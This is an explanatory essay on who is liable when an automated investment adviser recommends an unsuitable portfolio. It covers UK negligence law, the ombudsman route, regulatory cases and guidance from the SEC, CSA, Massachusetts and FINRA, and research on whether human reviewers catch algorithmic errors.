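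To prove breach, the client has to show that the portfolio was unsuitable on the day the firm recommended it. The later fall in shares does not prove this. Better evidence is that the client needed the money in four years and that, under the firm's own approved scale, 40% would have been in shares. The firm might reply that it bought a reputable tool, tested it and had an adviser check the result. This can be a defence in negligence, because the law requires only reasonable care. It is weak here because the adviser could see the questionnaire and the portfolio, and would probably have noticed the mismatch by reading them carefully.

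The firm answers to the client for both the software and the adviser, so the client does not have to prove which was more to blame. Without that rule, the firm could blame the software, the supplier could blame the adviser, and the client would have to investigate a system that neither company wants to let outsiders examine.

Causation depends on what would have happened if the table had been correct. The firm would have proposed 40% shares, and the client would probably have accepted, since they accepted the 80% proposal without asking for changes. The evidence would be different if the client had asked for more risk by email.

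The firm may also blame the market. HSBC tried this in *Rubenstein v HSBC* (2012), after an adviser recommended a fund to a client who wanted no risk to his capital. The fund lost money in the 2008 financial crisis. The trial judge found the advice negligent but blamed the loss on extraordinary market turmoil. The Court of Appeal held the bank liable because the advice should have protected the client from that kind of risk. The example client could make the same argument about the extra £80,000 in shares.

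The amount of the loss depends on when someone measures it. Just after the fall, the client has £160,000 and would have had £180,000 in the suitable portfolio, so the avoidable loss is £20,000. If both portfolios then rebalance to their targets and shares rise by 10%, the client's £128,000 in shares and £32,000 in bonds become £172,800. The suitable portfolio, with £72,000 in shares and £108,000 in bonds, becomes £187,200, which narrows the gap to £14,400. If shares instead recover to their old price, the gap is only about £1,300, but a client who withdrew the money at the bottom would still have lost the full £20,000.

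If shares had risen from the start, the client would have made a profit even though the advice was unsuitable. Clients who make a profit seldom complain, so the firm may not hear about a faulty table until the market falls.

### What is hard to prove

Disputes with human advisers are often about who said what in a meeting. Software can keep a much better record, but only if someone has set it up to.

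| What is in dispute | Why it can be hard to prove | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What the client told the firm | The system may keep only the latest answers | Dated copies of every answer and edit |
| What the algorithm proposed | The firm may have corrected the table since | The saved proposal, with the versions of the software and table in use that day |
| Whether 80% was a fault or a policy | Both produce the same portfolio | The approved table and the reasons for it |
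| What the adviser checked | An approval looks the same whether or not the adviser read the file | Screens viewed, time spent, notes and earlier runs |
| What sound advice would have been | The client cannot run the firm's system | A rerun of the client's answers through the corrected table |
| What the client would have done | The client never saw the other proposal | Emails, recorded calls and past investment choices |

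One advantage of algorithmic advice over human advice is that a firm can rerun it. Provided the firm kept the client's answers, it can put them through a corrected table and see the result at once. It cannot rerun a meeting to see what the adviser would have recommended with more care.

The firm or its supplier holds nearly all of these records, while the client has the burden of proof. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume causation in some cases, but it announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal. Under older rules, a court can still order a firm to disclose relevant documents and can draw its own conclusions if important records are missing. The suitability report is often the best place to start, because the client already has it. If it describes a client with a low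 capacity for loss and recommends 80% shares, it may be enough to prove the breach without any evidence about the software.

Firms also need to keep records long enough to defend a claim. UK firms generally have to keep records of this kind for at least five years, but a client usually has six years to sue, and sometimes longer if the problem was hidden. A firm that deletes its old tables after five years could face a claim in the sixth with no way to show what its system did.

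### Ombudsman or court

Most UK clients with a loss of this size would do better with the Financial Ombudsman Service than in court. The client first complains to the firm, which normally has eight weeks to respond. If the client is not satisfied, the ombudsman investigates free of charge.

A court decides whether the firm broke a legal duty, while an ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances, taking into account the law, the regulator's rules and good industry practice. The ombudsman can therefore consider the Consumer Duty, even though a client cannot sue a firm for breaching it. The ombudsman can also require the firm to produce information, so the client does not have to know which log to ask for.

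Court is riskier for the client than the ombudsman because the fee to start a £20,000 claim is 5%, or £1,000, and an expert who can examine the software might cost more than the client lost. A court has no limit on compensation, but the ombudsman's limit, £445,000 for complaints referred in the year from April 2025, is far more than this client needs. An ombudsman's decision binds the firm if the client accepts it. However, the Court of Appeal held in *Clark v In Focus* (2014) that someone who accepts an award cannot then sue for the rest of the same loss.

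Through either route, this client could recover £20,000 while the other 199 get nothing. Ombudsmen decide one complaint at a time, and clients who don't know about the fault won't complain. The FCA can require a firm to review past cases and pay redress, and according to Business Quarter, firms already have to monitor customer outcomes and put problems right. If the firm couldn't pay the £4 million bill, the UK's compensation scheme could pay each client up to £85,000 for an investment claim.

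The best-known rulings on automated investment come from regulators. In 2022, three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges over their robo-adviser. The SEC found that Schwab had misled clients about how it set the amount of cash in their portfolios. Schwab made money by lending that cash, and its own data showed that the cash would lower clients' returns in most market conditions. The case concerned the core allocation decision, which the SEC treated as Schwab's.

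The case of AXA Rosenberg, which managed money mostly for institutions, is closer to that of the faulty table. An error in the code of its investment model disabled an important risk control. Staff found the error in 2009, but the firm did not tell clients until 2010. In 2011 it agreed to repay clients $217 million and pay a $25 million penalty. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, so the cases show whom the regulator pursued but not how a court would handle a contested claim from a retail client.

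### Is the algorithm's advice the firm's own act?

One argument for firm liability is that the firm has already made the decision by the time the client arrives. It chose the questions, the scoring rule, the portfolios and the mapping between them. BMO SmartFolio's two five-level ratings have 25 possible combinations, and its rules set the risk profile for each in advance. The client's answers only determine which combination applies. On this view, the choice of the 80% portfolio was the firm's act because the firm put the rules into use, even though nobody there wanted that portfolio for this client.

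Singapore's Court of Appeal reasoned in a similar way in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Automated systems had traded cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market price, and the court had to decide what one of the parties knew. The majority looked at what the person who wrote that party's program knew, because the program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output.

The argument fits less well if the system learns from data. The firm chooses the data and the goal, but it has to run the system to find out what it recommends. If the system keeps retraining itself, a client who applies in June may get a different portfolio than the same answers would have produced in May, although nobody at the firm decided on the change. The firm still chose to use a system that could change in this way, how much to test it, and what limits to set.

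Nobody can list all the answers a text generator might give, but *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia, gives some idea of how a tribunal might respond to a wrong one. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The decision binds no other court, and it did not depend on how the chatbot produced its answer. But the reasoning would apply easily to an advisory firm that lets a chatbot speak to clients in its name.

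The firm can therefore be liable even if it did not determine every outcome in advance. Article 54(1) makes the firm responsible because it provides the service, whether or not it could have predicted the recommendation. Predictability matters more in negligence, where a firm could argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the fault. That defence is more plausible for a learning system than for a table with five rows, but a firm that cannot predict its system's advice also has more reason to check each recommendation before the client sees it.

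Evidence is a bigger problem. A language model may recommend 40% shares on one run and 80% on the next, so a rerun does not show what the client received. The firm therefore has to save the original output, instructions and model version. There may also be no approved table to compare the output with, in which case an independent expert would have to say what was suitable. A firm can avoid much of this by using a fixed table to choose the portfolio and the language model only to explain it. The allocation is then as easy to check as before, but the explanation can still mislead, for example by describing an 80% share portfolio as cautious.

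## What must the reviewing adviser do before signing off?

The firm is responsible to the client whoever made the mistake, but a regulator, an employer or occasionally a court can still hold the reviewing adviser personally accountable. What the adviser should have done depends on which of three different jobs the firm meant by "review", and firms do not always specify.

### Facts, fit and the model

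| | Fact check | Fit check | Model check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Are the client's answers complete, current and consistent? | Does this allocation suit this client? | Does the algorithm produce suitable results for all clients? |
| Information | Current and earlier answers, notes of any contact | The answers, the risk score, the portfolio and what it could lose | The approved rules, test results, outcomes for many clients |
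| Time | Minutes, or longer with a phone call | Minutes for a simple portfolio | Days or weeks, and again after each change |
| Authority | To contact the client and correct the record | To reject or change the allocation | To stop the system |
| Who can do it | An individual adviser | An individual adviser | People with technical expertise |

In the invented example, the adviser would find nothing wrong in the fact check, because the client answered honestly. The adviser should catch the error in the fit check, because 80% in shares is too much for someone who needs the money in four years. But if the adviser corrects only this portfolio, the other 199 clients will still have uncorrected ones. Only a model check, or a report from the adviser that prompts one, would help them.

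A smaller error is harder to see. If the table were wrong by one row, a competent adviser might think either portfolio was reasonable. The firm could solve this by giving the adviser a copy of the approved table, since comparing a score with five rows takes seconds, but there is no similarly quick check for a system that learns from data.

Whether advisers have enough time for these checks depends mostly on how many advisers the firm employs. If the fact and fit checks together take 15 minutes, checking all 10,000 of the firm's clients once a year would take 2,500 hours, which is less than the work of two full-time advisers. An adviser who clears 200 cases a day spends 2.4 minutes on each, and at that pace the checks would take 400 hours. Rushing therefore saves the firm little more than one salary. A half-hour phone call with every client would add 5,000 hours, which helps explain why some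 firms call only when an answer looks doubtful.

Regulators generally expect the firm to arrange the model check. In February 2017 guidance on robo-advisers, reprinted in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), SEC staff suggested that a firm's compliance policies cover testing the code before and after launch and overseeing any outside company that develops it. The Canadian Securities Administrators want testing in proportion to the AI system's role, by people with the necessary expertise (*Applicability of Canadian Securities Laws and the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2024). The adviser's part is to report odd results, and the firm has to give the adviser someone to report them to.

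### Canada: a registered person decides

In the Canadian model, an individually registered adviser, called an "advising representative", does both the fact check and the fit check. When the CSA described this model in Staff Notice 31-342 in 2015, representatives at most firms reviewed the software's preliminary choice of allocation, but at some firms they chose the allocation without software.

The firm cannot delegate the suitability decision to anyone outside it or rely on client information that a referrer collected. It must also have enough representatives as its client numbers grow, though the CSA set no maximum caseload or minimum time per file. *CSA provides guidance for portfolio managers*, a statement from Quebec's regulator, the AMF, presented the CSA's notice as correcting the idea that Canada permits "advice without a representative".

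CSA staff preferred simple products because judging their suitability is a "comparatively straight-forward exercise". They said they would look more carefully at any firm that wanted to offer more complex products.

The notice still stands. The Alberta Securities Commission's *Regulatory Instrument Details* lists no proposed amendments, and the CSA relied on it in its 2024 notice on AI. Under the 2024 notice, representatives remain responsible for their recommendations even if AI is the primary means of providing the service. They may use AI to research investments and compare them with a client's needs, as long as they take reasonable steps to verify its sources and treat the output only as an input to their own decision. The CSA also accepts automatic rebalancing within narrow limits. In December 2024, it did not believe that an AI system could replace the representative as the decision-maker,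 but it said its views might change with the technology.

A representative can be responsible for an allocation that came from a system they cannot inspect. To address this, the CSA requires a high degree of explainability where AI is directly involved in suitability and trading decisions for clients. Without it, the firm may not understand or control those decisions well enough to be responsible for them.

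Andrew Kriegler, head of the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), which oversees the country's investment dealers, has suggested a different solution. He told a dealers' conference that as firms rely more on technology, accountability will have to move gradually from the individual adviser to the firm. Investment Executive reports that he was not announcing a rule change. But CIRO's examiners are already looking at firms' systems. They will review the controls dealers use to make sure AI works as designed, according to Insurance Portal's *Investment dealers encouraged to prioritize key issues outlined by regulator*.

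Firms also have trouble with these checks when no AI is involved. Doll's *Under the bright lights* describes findings that the CSA and CIRO published in December 2025 from compliance reviews of 105 firms. Common deficiencies included poor collection of client information and poor suitability assessments.

### Massachusetts: telling the client what the adviser adds

Massachusetts concentrates on what the adviser tells the client. In April 2016 its Securities Division took the position that fully automated robo-advisers, as typically structured, "may be inherently unable to act as fiduciaries", partly because they relied on a brief questionnaire and did not usually ask about assets held elsewhere. A human adviser could supply what was missing. William Galvin, the state official in charge of the Division, called that "a positive step" in ThinkAdvisor's *Advisors Must Tell Clients About Their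 Robo Use* (2016), but said clients had to understand the robo-adviser's role and limitations.

On 14 July 2016 the Division issued a policy statement for advisers who use another company's robo-adviser to allocate and trade their clients' money. The adviser must:

- name the robo-adviser, make clear that it uses algorithms and describe what it does;
- tell clients if they could get the same service directly, without the adviser's fee;
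- explain what the adviser provides in return for that fee;
- list the services the adviser cannot provide;
- say whether the robo-adviser limits the choice of products.

Advisers have to write this in plain English and in their own words, because the Division does not accept "cookie-cutter" text.

An adviser who cannot select, change or customise the portfolio must tell the client so. This rule is probably the most useful in the document for anyone relying on human review, because it shows that such an adviser's approval cannot change the allocation. An adviser who thinks the robo-adviser's products are wrong for a client must also tell the client that and act accordingly.

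The Division also looks at whether the adviser earns the fee. Suppose a client with $200,000 pays the robo-adviser 0.25% a year ($500) and the adviser 1% ($2,000). The adviser would have to show what the client gets for the $2,000. An adviser who disclosed doing almost nothing would meet the disclosure rules but have trouble justifying that fee. However, the statement does not cover how advisers should check an allocation or what they should record.

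The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Policy Statements* still lists the statement, alongside items from October 2025. The statement covers advisers registered with the state, about 700 in 2016; larger firms generally register with the SEC. In a related rule, the Division's *Guidance on IA Advertisements and Solicitors* (2022) bars advisers from giving a client a recommendation that someone else prepared unless they disclose that fact. The SEC staff's 2017 guidance suggests that federally registered robo-advisers explain how far people are involved, for example that staff oversee the algorithm but may not monitor each account.

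An adviser may be able to use such disclosures to reduce their own duty, within limits. The law firm Morgan Lewis argued in 2016 that the standard of care depends on the services the client has agreed to. The Massachusetts regulators accepted that a contract can narrow the relationship to some extent, but said they would not let it eliminate the core fiduciary duty. An adviser could therefore probably agree with the client not to test the code, but it would be much harder to sign off a portfolio as suitable and then disclaim responsibility for checking that it fits the client's needs.

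### FINRA's guidance on AI

Newer American guidance concerns generative AI and is addressed to firms. FINRA, which oversees brokers and not investment advisers as such, released its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025 and discussed AI agents in it for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In the report's AI section, *GenAI*, FINRA reminds firms that its rules are meant to be technology-neutral and suggests that they consider having people review the model's outputs, logging prompts and outputs, and recording which model version they used and when.

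FINRA published the next edition on 7 December 2026. A quarter of its member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). The suggested safeguards for AI agents include keeping them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, logging their actions and making clear who can shut them down.

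FINRA presents these as suggestions, and they do not cover what an individual should check before approving an output. Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reported in August that few firms had adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI. Advisers at firms without such policies have to guess what their approval covers, and after a loss a tribunal may have to guess as well.

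### Approving a bad proposal or overriding a good one

An adviser can get into trouble either way, but the legal standard does not require the adviser to be right every time.

In a British negligence claim over an approval, the court would ask whether the adviser used the skill and care of a reasonably competent adviser. The FCA applies a similar standard to individuals, who must act with due skill, care and diligence. It treats them as in breach only if they acted deliberately or fell below what was reasonable in all the circumstances. The adviser who glanced at the 80% portfolio and approved it would probably fail this test. An adviser who had no access to the approved table and missed a one-row error would have a good defence.

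Clients normally claim against the firm, but they can sometimes claim against an employee. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001) the Court of Appeal held an employed surveyor personally liable to a house buyer for a careless valuation after his employer had gone bankrupt. A client of an insolvent advisory firm might try the same argument against the adviser who signed off on the advice.

The same standard of care applies when the adviser overrides the algorithm. The algorithm's proposal is evidence of what was suitable, but several allocations can suit the same client, and the adviser is not liable just because the rejected allocation would have done better. Suppose the algorithm correctly proposes 40% shares, and the adviser raises this to 60% after the client mentions a large inheritance due next year. Shares then fall by 25%, and the client loses £30,000 instead of £20,000. If the inheritance was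 real and the adviser checked it, 60% may well have been suitable. But if the adviser did not record the reason for the change, the file shows only that the software proposed a safer portfolio and the adviser increased the risk.

Advisers are less likely to face a claim for being cautious. If the adviser had cut shares to 20% and the market had risen by 25%, the client would have gained £10,000 instead of £20,000. That client is also £10,000 worse off but may never notice. Advisers therefore have reason to approve what the software proposes, and to reduce the risk if they change anything.

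Experiments in medicine, where doctors face the same dilemma, suggest that agreeing with the machine is often safer for the professional. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Doctors who accepted a recommendation of standard care had a lower risk of liability than those who rejected it. But rejecting a recommendation of unusual care, and so giving standard treatment, did not similarly reduce the risk.

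Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved. The share was 73% when the AI had found the bleed and 50% when the AI had missed it too, although the difference between 50% and 56% could be chance. When participants were told how often the AI raised false alarms, fewer blamed the radiologist for disagreeing with it.

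Both experiments used members of the public reading short stories. Judges, arbitrators and ombudsmen decide most investment disputes, and they may be more willing to ask whether the adviser had a good reason. The adviser must still be able to prove that reason, preferably with a note written before anyone knew how the market would move.

A note on an approval should explain why the portfolio suits the client, for example that the money is needed in four years and that the client could afford to lose £20,000 if shares fell 25%. A note on an override should record the original proposal, the fact or judgement that led to the change, its source, and what the adviser told the client. An adviser who suspects a fault in the model, or has too little time to review cases, should report this in writing and keep the reply on file. What is "reasonable in all the circumstances" can depend on caseload,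 but that argument is weak if the adviser signed thousands of approvals without complaint. The tool's known error rate is also worth recording, given the radiology results. All these notes should be in the firm's own system, since advisers who change jobs usually cannot take client files with them.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks good records would not solve the underlying problem. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human becomes a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame for a system they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

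One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and many accounts blamed operator error. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with because of automation.

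The reviewing adviser is in a similar position in some respects. The client knows the adviser's name but has probably never heard of the supplier. Contracts can reinforce this. ThinkAdvisor's *How to Regulate Hybrid Robos* (2017) argued that the agreement between a technology provider and an adviser should leave the adviser with fiduciary responsibility to the client. But the pilots had minutes to understand what was happening, while an adviser can usually wait a day, phone the client or refuse to sign. If the firm's targets make this impossible, the firm itself has created the crumple zone. Elish's argument therefore applies best to hidden faults in the model and to advisers with no time or power to intervene, and does little to excuse an adviser who had the questionnaire and the 80% portfolio on the same screen.

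Experiments partly support Elish. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for a pedestrian's death when a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made errors, the machine received less blame. The invented example involves two errors, because the table was wrong and the adviser failed to correct it.

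People also seem to expect human advisers to carry more responsibility from the start. In another set of experiments, participants imagined sitting on a company board making an investment decision, or on a committee for clinical trials, and chose between a human and an algorithmic adviser. They rated the human as more responsible, and the more responsible they considered the human, the more likely they were to choose one. A disclaimer of responsibility lowered the human's rating but not the algorithm's. No participant had money at stake, so real clients may react differently. Still, clients may want a human adviser partly to have someone to hold responsible, which would give a hybrid firm a commercial reason to name a human approver even if that person does little.

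The main reply to Elish is that personal responsibility keeps reviewers attentive. An adviser who could lose their registration over a careless approval has more reason to read the questionnaire than one whose employer always pays. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested the general idea in *Accountability and automation bias*, with simulated flight tasks in which an automated aid sometimes failed. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

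That is a good reason to hold advisers responsible for the fact and fit checks, provided the firm also judges them on accuracy. An adviser whose pay depends on the number of files cleared is held accountable mainly for speed. The reply is much weaker for faults the adviser cannot see. An adviser who has never seen the approved table cannot spot a one-row error, however carefully they look, and blaming them for it gives the firm less reason to check the table.

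## Does human review catch the algorithm's mistakes?

Human review catches some mistakes, but there is little evidence that it catches most. No study seems to have shown working advisers unsuitable portfolios and counted how many they stopped. The closest evidence is about the allocations advisers choose themselves, how people in other fields treat a machine's recommendations, and what advisers do in hybrid services.

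### How advisers allocate money without an algorithm

An adviser who reviews a portfolio by eye compares it with what they would have recommended, so the review is only as good as that judgement. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) studied such judgements in *Retail Financial Advice*, using the records of more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients. They asked what explains the "risky share", the proportion of a client's portfolio held in shares.

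Risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income, occupation, financial knowledge and other recorded client traits together explained only 12% of the variation in risky share between clients. Adding the adviser's identity raised the figure to 30%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile for risk to one at the 75th raised the risky share by 20 percentage points.

To test whether this happens simply because cautious clients pick cautious advisers, the researchers followed clients whose adviser had died, retired or resigned. These clients had not chosen to switch, yet their portfolios moved away from the old adviser's usual allocation and toward the new adviser's. Advisers also tended to recommend what they owned themselves. In their 2014 working paper, Foerster and colleagues called an adviser's own risk-taking "far and away the strongest predictor" of their clients' risk-taking. Most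 of the variation remained unexplained, however, and some of it may be sensible tailoring to facts missing from the data.

Advisers did respond to risk tolerance, putting an average of 40% of the portfolio in risky assets for the least tolerant clients and 80% for the most tolerant. The suitable portfolio in the invented example also has 40% in risky assets and the faulty one 80%, so most advisers who read that file would probably see that something was wrong. But a one-row error in a table like BMO SmartFolio's changes the portfolio by about as much as a cautious adviser's recommendation normally differs from a bold one's, so a reviewer could easily mistake it for a difference of opinion.

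Advisers can also be wrong about what makes a good investment. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) examined more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients at two Canadian firms between 1999 and 2013. The advisers' clients traded frequently, bought funds that had recently done well, preferred expensive actively managed funds and diversified too little. The advisers invested their own money the same way, which suggests that the commissions critics often blame don't fully explain poor advice. After costs, advisers and clients both trailed passive benchmarks by about 3% a year. The advisers kept these habits after leaving the industry, when they no longer had clients to impress.

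An honest adviser can therefore make a sound proposal worse, for example by replacing a cheap index fund with last year's best-performing fund. Rules against conflicts of interest would not prevent this, because the adviser believes the change is an improvement.

The Canadian advisers sold mutual funds, owed no fiduciary duty and built portfolios without seeing an algorithm's proposal, so advisers who review one may behave differently. But Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) found a similar pattern in *Financial advice behavior*, where they gave descriptions of hypothetical clients to professional advisers and language models. The advisers strongly projected their own portfolios onto the clients.

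### What people do with a machine's recommendation

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as the adviser who approved the 80% portfolio did. It can also lead a reviewer to miss a problem, such as contradictory answers, because the software did not flag it.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated breast scans with help from what they were told was an AI system. The system suggested the wrong category for 12 of 40 scans, much as in a seeded-error test. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

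Expertise also helped somewhat in education. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made tutoring decisions with AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and online participants about 76%. People who saw no AI suggestions did better on those questions. When the AI gave written reasons, tutors and online participants no longer differed significantly. This is a concern for hybrid services that use a language model to explain portfolios, because a fluent explanation could make a bad portfolio seem more convincing to an expert.

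People can also trust a machine too little. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which doctors, judges and supply-chain workers discounted good advice from an algorithm. It also cites one in which recruiters screened CVs less well because they trusted a high-performing AI too much. An adviser reviewing an algorithm's proposals can make both mistakes, approving a faulty proposal and changing a sound one.

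The net effect varies. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) estimates the average from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Few of these experiments concerned finance. The results are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so that different tasks can be compared.

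| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, where the human alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than the human | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people did better with AI's help, but when the AI was better than people at the task, adding a person made the results worse. A person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. In one experiment they cite, the AI was right about 73% of bird pictures, people were right about 81%, and together they reached 90%. When the same experimenters used the same design for spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but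 people alone scored 55%, and together they scored 69%.

Newer AI has not changed the average result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI and draws on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers up to October 2026. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one service. In the 2024 analysis, adding people did the most harm on tasks where the AI alone was better than the human, and there will be more of these tasks as models improve.

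Accuracy counts all errors equally, so these averages do not show that review wastes money. Suppose reviewers in the invented example catch half of the 200 faulty proposals but also spoil 5% of the 9,800 sound ones. That leaves 100 of the original faulty portfolios and adds 490 new ones, so 590 clients have the wrong portfolio, compared with 200 without review. But if shares fall as in the example, the reviewers will also have prevented £2 million of losses. Review then still saves clients money overall if the spoiled proposals cost them less than about £4,080 each. The cost could easily stay below that if reviewers change clients' allocations by only a few percentage points, but it might not if they often change them by 20.

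### Bankers with the final say

The most relevant experiment with finance professionals took place at a large German savings bank in 2021. Yang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether personal loans would default, and it predicted correctly for 73% of the loans they had set aside for testing. Twenty-seven experienced bankers then each assessed ten loans, once on their own and once after seeing the AI's risk rating. They made the final decision on whether to recommend each loan as an investment and earned more money for accurate recommendations.

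The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases, so they disagreed in about 81 of 270. The bankers were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.23). A loan either defaults or does not, so in each disagreement exactly one side was right. The reported averages imply that the AI was right in about 45 of the disagreements and the bankers in about 36.

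The bankers introduced at least as many errors as they removed, but a supervisor who saw only that 30% disagreement rate could wrongly conclude that they were reviewing the AI's work carefully and improving it. The estimate is imprecise because the study had only 27 bankers, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a range from 8 points worse than the AI to 2 points better. The bankers also saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI and could not call the borrower, so an adviser who can speak to the client has more to contribute.

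The researchers then gave the advice to customers visiting two of the bank's branches and analysed the responses of 130 of them. Some were told that the advice came from an AI, some that it came from a banker working with an AI, and some received the same banker's advice with no mention of AI. Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice of a banker with an AI than that of the AI alone. Mentioning the AI made no significant difference to whether they followed the banker's advice. A further online experiment suggested that people followed the banker because of emotional trust, and found no evidence that they expected better advice.

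Customers who followed the recommendations were better off in this case, because seven of the ten were right. But a banker's involvement would presumably also make customers more likely to follow bad advice.

Clients are only a partial check on the algorithm's errors. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) randomly gave 400 Korean pension savers one of two quite different AI recommendations. About 37% of the difference carried through to their final portfolios, and giving reasons for the recommendation had no detectable effect. At that rate, a 40-point error in the proposed share of equities would shift a client's own choice by about 15 points. In a French service where investors keep the final say, those who rebalance typically follow the robo-adviser, according to Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* Clients who have given the firm discretion don't decide whether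 to follow the recommendation.

### What advisers add in hybrid services

The best field evidence on hybrid advice shows that advisers keep clients in the service. *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2014 to 2018 on a large American service, which an earlier version of the study, *Algorithm Aversion* (2023), names as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services. An algorithm drew up the financial plan and portfolio. A human adviser then explained the plan, completed the sign-up and supported the client afterwards.

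The service assigned clients to whichever adviser was free. This was close to random, so the researchers could compare similar clients who had different advisers. They divided advisers into two groups by how many of their other clients had stayed. After three years, 90.6% of clients with a high-retention adviser were still in the service, compared with 86.8% of those with a low-retention adviser. The difference was larger after poor returns. High-retention advisers met their clients more often in normal times, while the others became more active only after losses, when it was too late to change many clients' minds.

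Advisers had almost no influence on the portfolios. The researchers first explained differences in clients' returns by the market and by the proportion each client held in shares. Adding the adviser's identity explained almost nothing more, even when they used the client's age instead of that proportion. For the Canadian advisers, by contrast, the adviser's identity mattered more than all the recorded facts about the client. The two studies used different methods, but automation seems to have removed most of the adviser's personal influence on the allocation. That protects clients from an adviser's bad habits but also removes the adviser's chance to correct the algorithm.

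The study does not show that these advisers missed errors, because nobody measured how many errors there were. If every adviser had corrected the same faults equally well, which adviser a client had would still have explained nothing. The study also compared advisers only with one another and had no group of clients without an adviser. But it does show that a hybrid service can benefit from human advisers who do not correct its allocations. The researchers estimate that clients of the better advisers valued them as much as an extra 0.3% a year in returns, and that keeping clients longer was worth about 0.26% of their assets to the firm.

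Reassuring a client can conflict with correcting an allocation. In the invented example, a worried client might phone the adviser after the 25% fall. Advice to stay invested would be sensible if the client held the suitable 40% portfolio, but it would keep this client in the wrong one. The adviser could find the fault by asking when the client needed the money, but would have little reason to ask if the firm rewarded advisers only for keeping clients.

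### Green's case against human oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In his view, people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. He thinks the policies still legitimise flawed algorithms, since an agency can cite the human reviewer instead of showing that the system works. He also argued that this shifts blame onto front-line staff, a problem Elish called the moral crumple zone.

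Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it.

The German experiment suggests that something similar can happen in financial advice. The bankers' involvement made customers more willing to follow the advice but did not make it more accurate. If a firm advertises that "an adviser reviews every portfolio", clients may rely on that review even though nobody has tested whether it improves the advice.

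A defender of human review can reply that an imperfect check is better than none. If reviewers in the invented example caught only 60 of the 200 faulty portfolios, they would still save clients £1.2 million, and one reviewer's report could expose the whole fault. Advice also differs from government because a client can usually choose another firm, while someone who applies for a public benefit has nowhere else to go. And an advisory firm does not escape liability by having a reviewer.

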